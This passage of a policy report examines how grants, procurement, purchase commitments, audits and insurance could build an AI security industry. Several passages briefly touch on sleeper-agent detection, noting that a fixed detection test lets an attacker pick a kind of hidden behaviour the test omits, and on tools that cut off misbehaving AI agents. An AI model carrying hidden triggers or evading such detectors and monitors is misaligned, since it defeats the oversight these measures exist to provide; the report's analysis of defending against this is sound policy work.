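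Those details would decide whether the programme worked. If the government matched each dollar equally, a bank that had planned to spend $2 million on scanning its software could spend $1 million, claim the other $1 million from the government and do no more scanning than before. A rural hospital with no money for security couldn't claim anything. The government could instead pay most of the cost for small hospitals and water companies, and let them count their staff's time as their contribution. It should also pay for installing patches, since many organisations already know about more flaws than they can fix.

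The Institute for Progress makes more detailed recommendations in IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025). Its plan would cost $2.4 billion over three years and has two parts:

- About $1.4 billion would go to nonprofit organisations that secure open-source software. They would use AI to find flaws and write patches, and would pay people to check the results.
- Another $1 billion would go to companies and nonprofits as fast grants for AI tools that help the staff of hospitals, power stations and other infrastructure install those patches.

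AI companies would give open-source maintainers early access to new models, free or at low cost. They would also give infrastructure defenders at least $1 billion a year in free or discounted AI for five years. In return, the government could speed up the companies' data centre permits. The real cost to the companies would be well below $1 billion a year because they normally sell AI at a profit.

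The second part addresses the harder problem. IFP cites an estimate that hospitals take an average of 491 days to install critical security updates on their equipment. A typical hospital or waterworks is also too small and too poor to interest a security startup. Since IFP published the plan, Anthropic has given many of the organisations that maintain important software free access to its AI, without a government programme. That weakens the case for paying to find more flaws, but not for paying people to check and install the repairs. IFP wants CISA to help approve who receives free AI, which would be difficult because the agency is so short-staffed.

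Free AI is useful only to people with the time and skill to apply it. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the seven teams spent $82,000 of the $350,000 available to them on AI models. They needed extra AI credits much less than they needed more reliable software.

### Objections to public funding

Critics argue that officials are bad at choosing companies, and they may be right. Among the Air Force winners, firms that officials ranked higher did not do noticeably better than lower-ranked ones. But the Open awards still helped, so an agency can do some good by making many small awards even if it can't predict which companies will do best. It should be more careful when it makes a few large awards, because each bad choice costs more.

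Leaving the choice to private investors also has problems. Most US states give tax credits to angel investors, people who put their own money into young companies. Howell and four co-authors found that these credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but didn't appear to create more high-tech firms or jobs. Much of the money went to slow-growing companies, and some investors claimed the credit for deals they would have made anyway. Investors hoping for a huge success paid little attention to a small tax saving.

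Another objection is that public money replaces private money, which economists call crowding out. In the Energy Department programme, Phase I awards made private investment more likely on average. But NBER reports signs of crowding out in both the energy and Air Force programmes among larger firms that had won many awards. The danger is greatest in fields that investors already fund. Companies that secure AI agents can raise hundreds of millions of dollars, so a grant to one of them would probably replace private money. A grant for research on sleeper agents is less likely to do so, because hardly anyone else is paying for it.

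Some firms also come to rely on grants. Critics call them "SBIR mills" because they win many awards but sell little. Seven companies in the Energy Department data each applied more than 50 times, although 71% of applicants applied only once. Howell found that a new award had 20% less effect on a firm's patents for each award the firm had already won.

Three researchers who took part in the National Academies' reviews of SBIR argue, in a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), that firms winning repeated defence awards often build rare skills and learn to work with a difficult customer. For every dollar of SBIR money they receive from the Pentagon, SBIR firms bring in more than $4 of other Pentagon funding. This doesn't show what they would have earned without the programme, but it suggests that the Pentagon values their work.

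Both sides could be right, because a firm may be very useful to the Pentagon even if another small award does little to change what the firm invents. In that case, the Pentagon should buy the firm's work through an ordinary contract and leave the award for a newcomer. The new limit on proposals may help, but it could also stop a good firm from applying when it has several strong ideas.

Finally, the organisations that benefit from a programme may gain too much influence over it, a problem known as capture. Under Kraprayoon's plan, the largest AI companies would supply the models that the whole consortium depended on. Under the ITIF plan, much of the $500 million would probably pay for those companies' products. Free credits can have a similar effect, because people who build their tools around one company's model may keep paying for it after the credits run out.

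IFP's partial remedy is to let any approved provider of security tools receive the free AI, whether or not it had won an earlier grant, so the first winners wouldn't have a permanent advantage. Agencies could also let recipients spend their credits on any company's models, including ones that are free to download. This would make companies less willing to donate, so the government would have to pay for more of the computing.

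## Creating buyers for security: procurement, commitments and requirements

A grant or prize can help a startup build a working prototype, but the company then needs customers. A government can buy the product, promise to buy it once it exists, or require other organisations to buy it.

### From a prototype to a government sale

Suppose a startup has built a tool that monitors AI agents and cuts off any that use systems they aren't supposed to. Banks already pay for it, and the startup now wants to sell it to the American military. It needs a prototype contract, permission to run its software on military networks, a security clearance and finally a production contract.

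The prototype contract is the easiest of these to get. Most federal purchases follow a long rulebook on pricing, accounting and competition, which puts off companies that have never sold to the government. Other transaction agreements are contracts outside most of those rules, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, uses them to pay for prototypes. Companies answer a published problem with a short pitch, and DIU aims to sign contracts within two or three months. If companies competed for the prototype contract and the prototype works, the military can move to a production contract without holding another competition.

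Officials have to plan for this shortcut from the start. In 2018 the Pentagon announced a production deal worth up to $950 million for REAN Cloud, a young company that had worked on a much smaller prototype. The Government Accountability Office upheld Oracle's complaint about the deal, partly because the prototype agreement hadn't provided for follow-on production. British law is looser. Sanchez-Graells explains in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* that the Procurement Act 2023 lets public bodies award prototype contracts directly, and warns that this could cause problems if combined with proposals for lighter procurement procedures.

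The startup then has to show that its software is safe to install. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, for example, was a call for software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data, with a deadline in September 2026. The software had to follow federal rules for protecting sensitive information and contain no publicly catalogued flaws of high or critical severity, and the company had to document its models and training data so that officials could evaluate them.

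Even then, the software can't run on a military network until an official accepts the remaining risk in writing. That decision often covers only one network, and another office may want its own tests. Cloud products for civilian agencies go through a government-wide scheme called FedRAMP. Companies have traditionally needed an agency to sponsor them, so a startup with no federal customers struggled to get the approval that would help it win its first.

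### The clearance circle

Security clearances create a similar problem. To handle classified information, a company needs a facility clearance, and an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, normally because a particular contract involves classified work. But a company without a clearance often can't see the classified problem it would have to solve to win that contract. For example, a startup might learn that an agency wants to monitor AI agents, but not which networks the agents use or which attackers the agency fears.

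DIU plans to break this circle by offering startups a small contract that gives them a reason to have a clearance. Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*, describes the process that officials set out on 10 September:

1. DIU invites companies in a chosen area of technology to apply.
2. The companies send information about their products, such as plans for future versions.
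3. A company that meets the criteria can receive a low-cost prototype contract.
4. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides whether to clear the company.
5. If it does, DIU holds the clearance on the company's behalf for a fixed period, probably more than a year.

The company can then take part in classified discussions before it competes for a large contract. The plan is part of DIU's Bridge Program, which began in August to speed up the military's use of commercial technology, according to *Defense Innovation Unit Unveils Bridge Program* (Edwards, 2026). The programme also addresses slow software approvals, testing, and the shortage of places where companies can do classified work.

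Officials expected to publish the first invitation within weeks of the announcement. They also said the clearance agency was processing cases five to six times faster than before for venture-backed startups that the Pentagon considers important. The agency now checks a company's people, premises and equipment at the same time instead of one after another, and uses AI to sort cases. The officials didn't say how many months the process takes, and other companies may still have a long wait.

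A startup with a facility clearance still needs personal clearances for its engineers and an approved room for them to work in. Having foreign investors can delay or prevent approval. If the company hasn't won a classified contract by the time DIU's sponsorship ends, it will need another sponsor. The plan will help AI security only if DIU picks AI security as one of its areas.

### Waiting for production money

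The Defense Innovation Unit has reported that about half of its completed prototype projects led to production. A prototype can succeed and still have no buyer, because the office that tested it may not control the budget for using it. The Pentagon also prepares its budgets long in advance. If a startup's tool passed its tests in the spring of 2027, the next budget that could include it would start in October 2028, unless officials took money from something else. A company with 20 employees who each cost $250,000 a year would spend $7.5 million on them during those 18 months.

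An established supplier may not have to wait. On 4 August 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a one-page memo telling officials to fund up to $243.9 million of services from the data company Palantir through March 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* that the memo didn't name the products or the budgets that would pay for them. A Pentagon official called such memos standard practice and said other companies benefit from them too, but wouldn't give examples.

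The memo shows that the Pentagon can find money quickly for a company its leaders already know. Repeated purchases can also lead to lock-in, where changing supplier becomes so expensive that the customer stays even if a better product appears. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to Palantir's Maven system. As more units build their work around one platform, a security startup may have to make its product work with that platform or sell through the platform's owner.

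Buyers can reduce lock-in through contract terms. In its call for space software, DIU asks for results in formats that no company owns, and for parts that the military can upgrade separately. Such terms are easiest to get before the purchase, when the supplier still has competitors.

### Promising to buy before the product exists

Some defences have so few likely customers that a company won't start work on them without a promised sale. An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a stated specification.

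Suppose a company could develop a tamper-proof enclosure for AI chips for $40 million, with an even chance of success. It earns nothing if it fails. Its margin on success, M, is what it receives from sales minus the cost of making the goods. To break even on average, it needs

½ × M ≥ $40 million, so M ≥ $80 million.

If each enclosure sells for $50,000 and costs $30,000 to make, the government has to promise to buy 4,000 of them. It would pay $200 million if the project worked and nothing if it failed.

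The $80 million is a minimum, because investors also want a return for waiting and for taking the risk. Competition raises the figure too. If two companies with the same costs and chance of success both tried, and shared the sales equally if both succeeded, each would expect three-eighths of the margin. The total margin would have to be about $107 million to attract them both, but the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 50% to 75%.

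The promise has to be binding because the company spends its money first. Once it has spent the $40 million, a government free to change its mind could offer $31,000 per enclosure, and the company might accept rather than sell nothing. Investors who expected this wouldn't pay for the development.

The best-known example is a commitment to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion toward vaccines for poor countries. To qualify, a vaccine had to protect against specified strains. Manufacturers agreed to supply it for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund paid them another $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of those doses.

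In a 2020 paper, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Vaccination rates in the poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Other differences between the two vaccines could explain part of that gap, and Kremer had promoted these commitments for years.

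Pfizer and GSK were already developing pneumococcal vaccines for rich countries, so the advance market commitment mainly gave them a reason to make more doses and sell them cheaply in poor ones. This case is therefore good evidence that a promise to buy can increase the supply of a nearly finished product, but weak evidence that it can produce an invention. In AI security, it supports a commitment to buy something like tamper-resistant enclosures, which engineers broadly know how to make, more strongly than a commitment to buy a sleeper-agent detector.

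An American programme to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other unconventional weapons was less successful, but it is a closer match for defences against hostile states because the government was almost the only customer. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for it over ten years. The largest early contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen, a small company developing an anthrax vaccine. VaxGen would get most of the money only when it delivered the vaccine. It ran into technical problems and missed a deadline for starting a trial, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. That month Congress created an agency that could also pay companies during development. A small security company might likewise need grants before a promised purchase becomes useful.

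### Whether a contract can define security

A commitment needs a specification that both the buyer and the seller can check. DIU's call for space software requires new data to reach the user within five seconds, which anyone can measure. Its ban on catalogued flaws is also easy to check, but a product could pass and still contain serious unreported flaws, which a capable attacker would look for.

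The Pentagon already uses a form of advance market commitment for drones. *Drone Dominance Program Opens $32M Solicitation for Reusable Bomber Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that manufacturers face a qualifying round and a test event called the Gauntlet. Unlike a drone's range and accuracy, a security tool's effectiveness can fall because an enemy has read the test rules.

If the government promised to buy any tool that found 95% of the sleeper agents in a test, companies would design detectors for the kinds of hidden behaviour they expected the test to contain, and an attacker could choose another kind. Vaccines have a milder version of this problem. In some places, pneumococcal strains that the vaccines didn't cover became more common after vaccination, but this happened over years and without anyone planning it.

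One solution is to keep the test secret, renew it regularly and pay in instalments. In the earlier example, the government could divide the margin into four equal payments and require the product to pass a new test before each of the last three. If the product had an 80% chance of passing each new test, and one failure ended the payments, the company could expect to receive about 74% of the promised total. The government would then have to promise about $108 million instead of $80 million, but the supplier would have a reason to keep improving the product.

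Live attackers could replace a fixed test. ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, has set aside an initial £10 million for an "Arena" where people will attack new security tools for AI agents. Anyone in the world will be able to compete for a multi-million-pound prize pool. A government could promise to buy tools that withstood attack there for a set period. But a foreign intelligence service wouldn't reveal its best methods to win a prize, so the results would be better evidence of protection against criminals than against states.

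Some components are easier to specify because they work the same way whatever the attacker tries. For example, engineers can test whether a device caps the data leaving a weight enclave over every kind of connection it has. For software, a contract could require a mathematical proof of a stated property. Components that meet their specifications don't guarantee a secure data centre, because an attacker might still bribe an employee to carry a disk out of the building. Advance commitments therefore seem better suited to components than to a complete SL5 facility.

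### Britain's two purchasing schemes

The UK has a scheme for AI chips that resembles an advance market commitment. In November 2025 the AI minister told a House of Lords committee that the government would spend up to £100 million on chips from British companies once they reached a performance benchmark (Narayan, 2025, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*). The promise was subject to checks on the companies.

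The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million and planned to award it that summer. The awards came in December, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Three companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million to supply a public supercomputer.

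The other is the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme, which the government launched in August 2026. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) explains that small companies often can't win public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash or track record of larger ones. According to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026), the scheme sets no minimum for turnover, assets or cash reserves, and can pay in advance if a company would otherwise run short of money. Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, with most expected to be between £1 million and £3 million. The companies keep the intellectual property.

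The government has since raised the budget to £180 million. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) reports that it announced the first two winners on 2 December. Arondite will receive £3.1 million to help the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers. Doubleword will receive £2 million to run freely downloadable models on British infrastructure for 18 months, and aims to halve the cost of the models' output. *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026) gives 7 December as the opening date for a second round.

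| | Chip commitment | R&D Procurement Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What the government pays for | Chips that reach a benchmark | Developing and testing a new capability |
| Budget | £150 million | £180 million |
| First awards | £146.8 million to three companies | £5.1 million to two companies |
| Who loses most if the technology fails | The company, if payment depends on the benchmark | The government |

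The R&D scheme is closer to a research grant than to an advance market commitment, because it pays for work before there is a finished product and doesn't promise to buy one afterwards. An early outline in Stotles' *Request for Information* described the expected result as a demonstration, not a final commercial product. The government would keep the right to use what the company developed. Funding and a customer willing to test the result are valuable to a startup, but Arondite and Doubleword will still have to win production contracts.

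Arondite's project should make the armed forces less dependent on any one AI developer, but could increase their dependence on Arondite itself. The project extends the company's Cobalt platform, which parts of the navy and army already use. The contract will determine whether the military can replace Cobalt as easily as it can replace the models that run on it.

The scheme also includes a security challenge, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, though neither of the first winners is working on it. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks for an "evidence-based, operational, and ideally automated" way for security chiefs to manage the risks of AI agents. This wording suits a research contract, under which the company and the centre can work out the details together. It would not work in an advance commitment, because nobody could say for certain whether a product had met it.

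The chip benchmark is much easier to define, but the government has invested in two of the three chip companies, Fractile and OLIX, through its Sovereign AI fund. The government may find it harder to reject late or disappointing chips from a company it partly owns.

### Demand created by rules

Governments can also create customers without spending much of their own money, by requiring companies to buy security products. If five AI developers each had to buy the chip enclosures, and the maker earned a margin of $16 million from each, it would make the same $80 million as under the government's promise. The developers would bear the cost. But a requirement doesn't guarantee sales to any particular company, so the maker could still lose them to a rival.

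In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield propose that governments set the results they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving the results, and governments would supervise them. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would work in a similar way.

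Clark and Hadfield argue that such a market would attract money and talent that public agencies can't. They also discuss failures of private oversight. For example, before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed, and the companies selling those investments had paid for the ratings. Clark and Hadfield think careful design can reduce this danger, and cite private certification of medical devices as a more hopeful example.

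*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compares four ways of getting developers to improve their security. It draws on seven American systems of security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and healthcare, and on interviews with experts from government and industry.

| Approach | Which developers it covers | Security it could achieve | Burden on developers |
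|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk models | High, including against hostile states | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Those that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Those that volunteer | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to cooperate | Low, with gains in a few areas | Very low |

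The ratings are the researchers' judgements. Government standards would require a new law and, in RAND's version, a new institute in the Commerce Department with power to inspect companies, test their defences and suspend their operations. Mitch and colleagues think strict rules may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the danger is smaller.

The strictest approach would probably create the most demand for security startups' defensive products. It might do less for companies that sell testing, because government staff would carry out their own attacks and inspections. Under federal authorisation or industry certification, developers would hire outside assessors, so a startup that sells red-teaming could prefer one of these weaker systems.

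Another limit of authorisation for federal use is that a developer that earns most of its money from businesses can give up government sales if the requirements are too expensive. RAND expects this to keep the requirements modest.

Industry certification is voluntary, but a powerful buyer can make it binding in practice by insisting on it. Credit card companies, for example, require shops to meet an industry security standard. But certification can become a box-ticking exercise that leaves a company insecure. Assessors certified the American retailer Target under this standard in September 2013, and a few weeks later hackers who had got in with a refrigeration contractor's login began stealing the details of about 40 million payment cards. Certification means that a company met a list of requirements on a certain date, so an attacker can still get in through any weakness the list left out.

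Strict rules can also favour large companies. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and resources. That works when a small company presents a small risk, but a small developer with a very capable model needs nearly as much protection as a large developer.

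### Audits and insurance

Illinois has already created demand for one security service, independent audits. In July 2026 it became the first American state to require them annually for large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The delay gives auditors time to hire and train staff, but the law covers few developers. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, the market would be worth $50 million a year, less than the $80 million that Irregular alone has raised.

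Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what a thorough audit should include. Auditors would see confidential information about a developer's models, staff decisions and defences against theft. They would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

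- Level 1 matches the best audits today, and all frontier developers should meet it.
- Level 2 gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements. The most advanced developers should reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

The paper also proposes ways to keep audits from becoming a yearly formality. An audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, and a new model or a serious incident would lead to another review. A nonprofit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be patterned on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

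Financial auditing also shows how rules can concentrate a market. Four firms audit nearly all of the largest American companies, which need auditors with offices in many countries and experience with complicated accounts. AI auditing could become concentrated too if accreditation is expensive or developers prefer well-known firms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialists could form consortia, which would let a small company with one rare skill take part.

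Governments could create more demand for audits through their own purchases, particularly in health and defence, where the paper recommends the strictest conditions. It also recommends that companies selling frontier AI to governments have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Many of its authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, and would gain from these proposals. The paper states that its listed authors don't necessarily agree with every claim.

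Requiring AI developers to carry insurance would create demand for security products and services. Insurers would want evidence of good security before offering cover, so developers would hire auditors or buy security tools. For this to work, policies have to be clear about which AI losses they cover. Some insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow this.

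Insurers will be less useful against the most capable attackers. Since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states, because one such attack could lead to more claims than insurers can pay. An insurer that won't have to pay for an attack has little reason to demand defences against it. Insurance could therefore help raise protection to SL3, but probably not to SL5.

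### Dependence on one political buyer

A company that sells mainly to one government can lose its market if politics change. For example, NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, requires agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The law firm expects this to affect AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

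An agency can terminate a contract for default if the company fails to do what it promised, and the company may then have to pay the government's extra cost of buying from someone else. An agency can also terminate for convenience, which doesn't require any failure by the company. The government then pays for completed work and some closing costs, but generally not for the profit the company expected on the rest. A startup could therefore do everything its contract requires and still lose most of the income it had planned on.

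The memorandum bars suppliers from being able to switch off AI that soldiers rely on, which could also cause problems for security products. The imagined startup's tool cuts off AI agents that misbehave. If the company ran it remotely, as many security vendors do, it could disable a military AI system. The company would probably have to let the military control the tool, and might then be slower to detect and respond to new attacks.

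The clause also makes purchase commitments more expensive. If the maker of chip enclosures thought there was a 20% chance that the government would cancel before buying any, it would need a promised margin of $100 million instead of $80 million, and taxpayers would pay the difference if the purchase went ahead.

Companies that test models have a further problem, because they may have to give officials unwelcome findings. The clause doesn't punish a bad test result, but a tester that relies on government contracts may worry about how officials will interpret "pattern of conduct". Congress may also find it harder to learn what such companies know. According to Crowell & Moring, the president ordered federal contractors in November 2026 to tell the White House immediately if Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials decide are legally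 privileged.

A startup can protect itself by finding other customers, including allied governments. But a company that makes parts for SL5 data centres has almost no commercial market and may face export controls on foreign sales, so it needs stronger terms, such as a cancellation fee that covers its development costs or money that Congress has already set aside. The vaccine donors gave manufacturers a similar assurance by signing binding agreements and having the World Bank back the payments.
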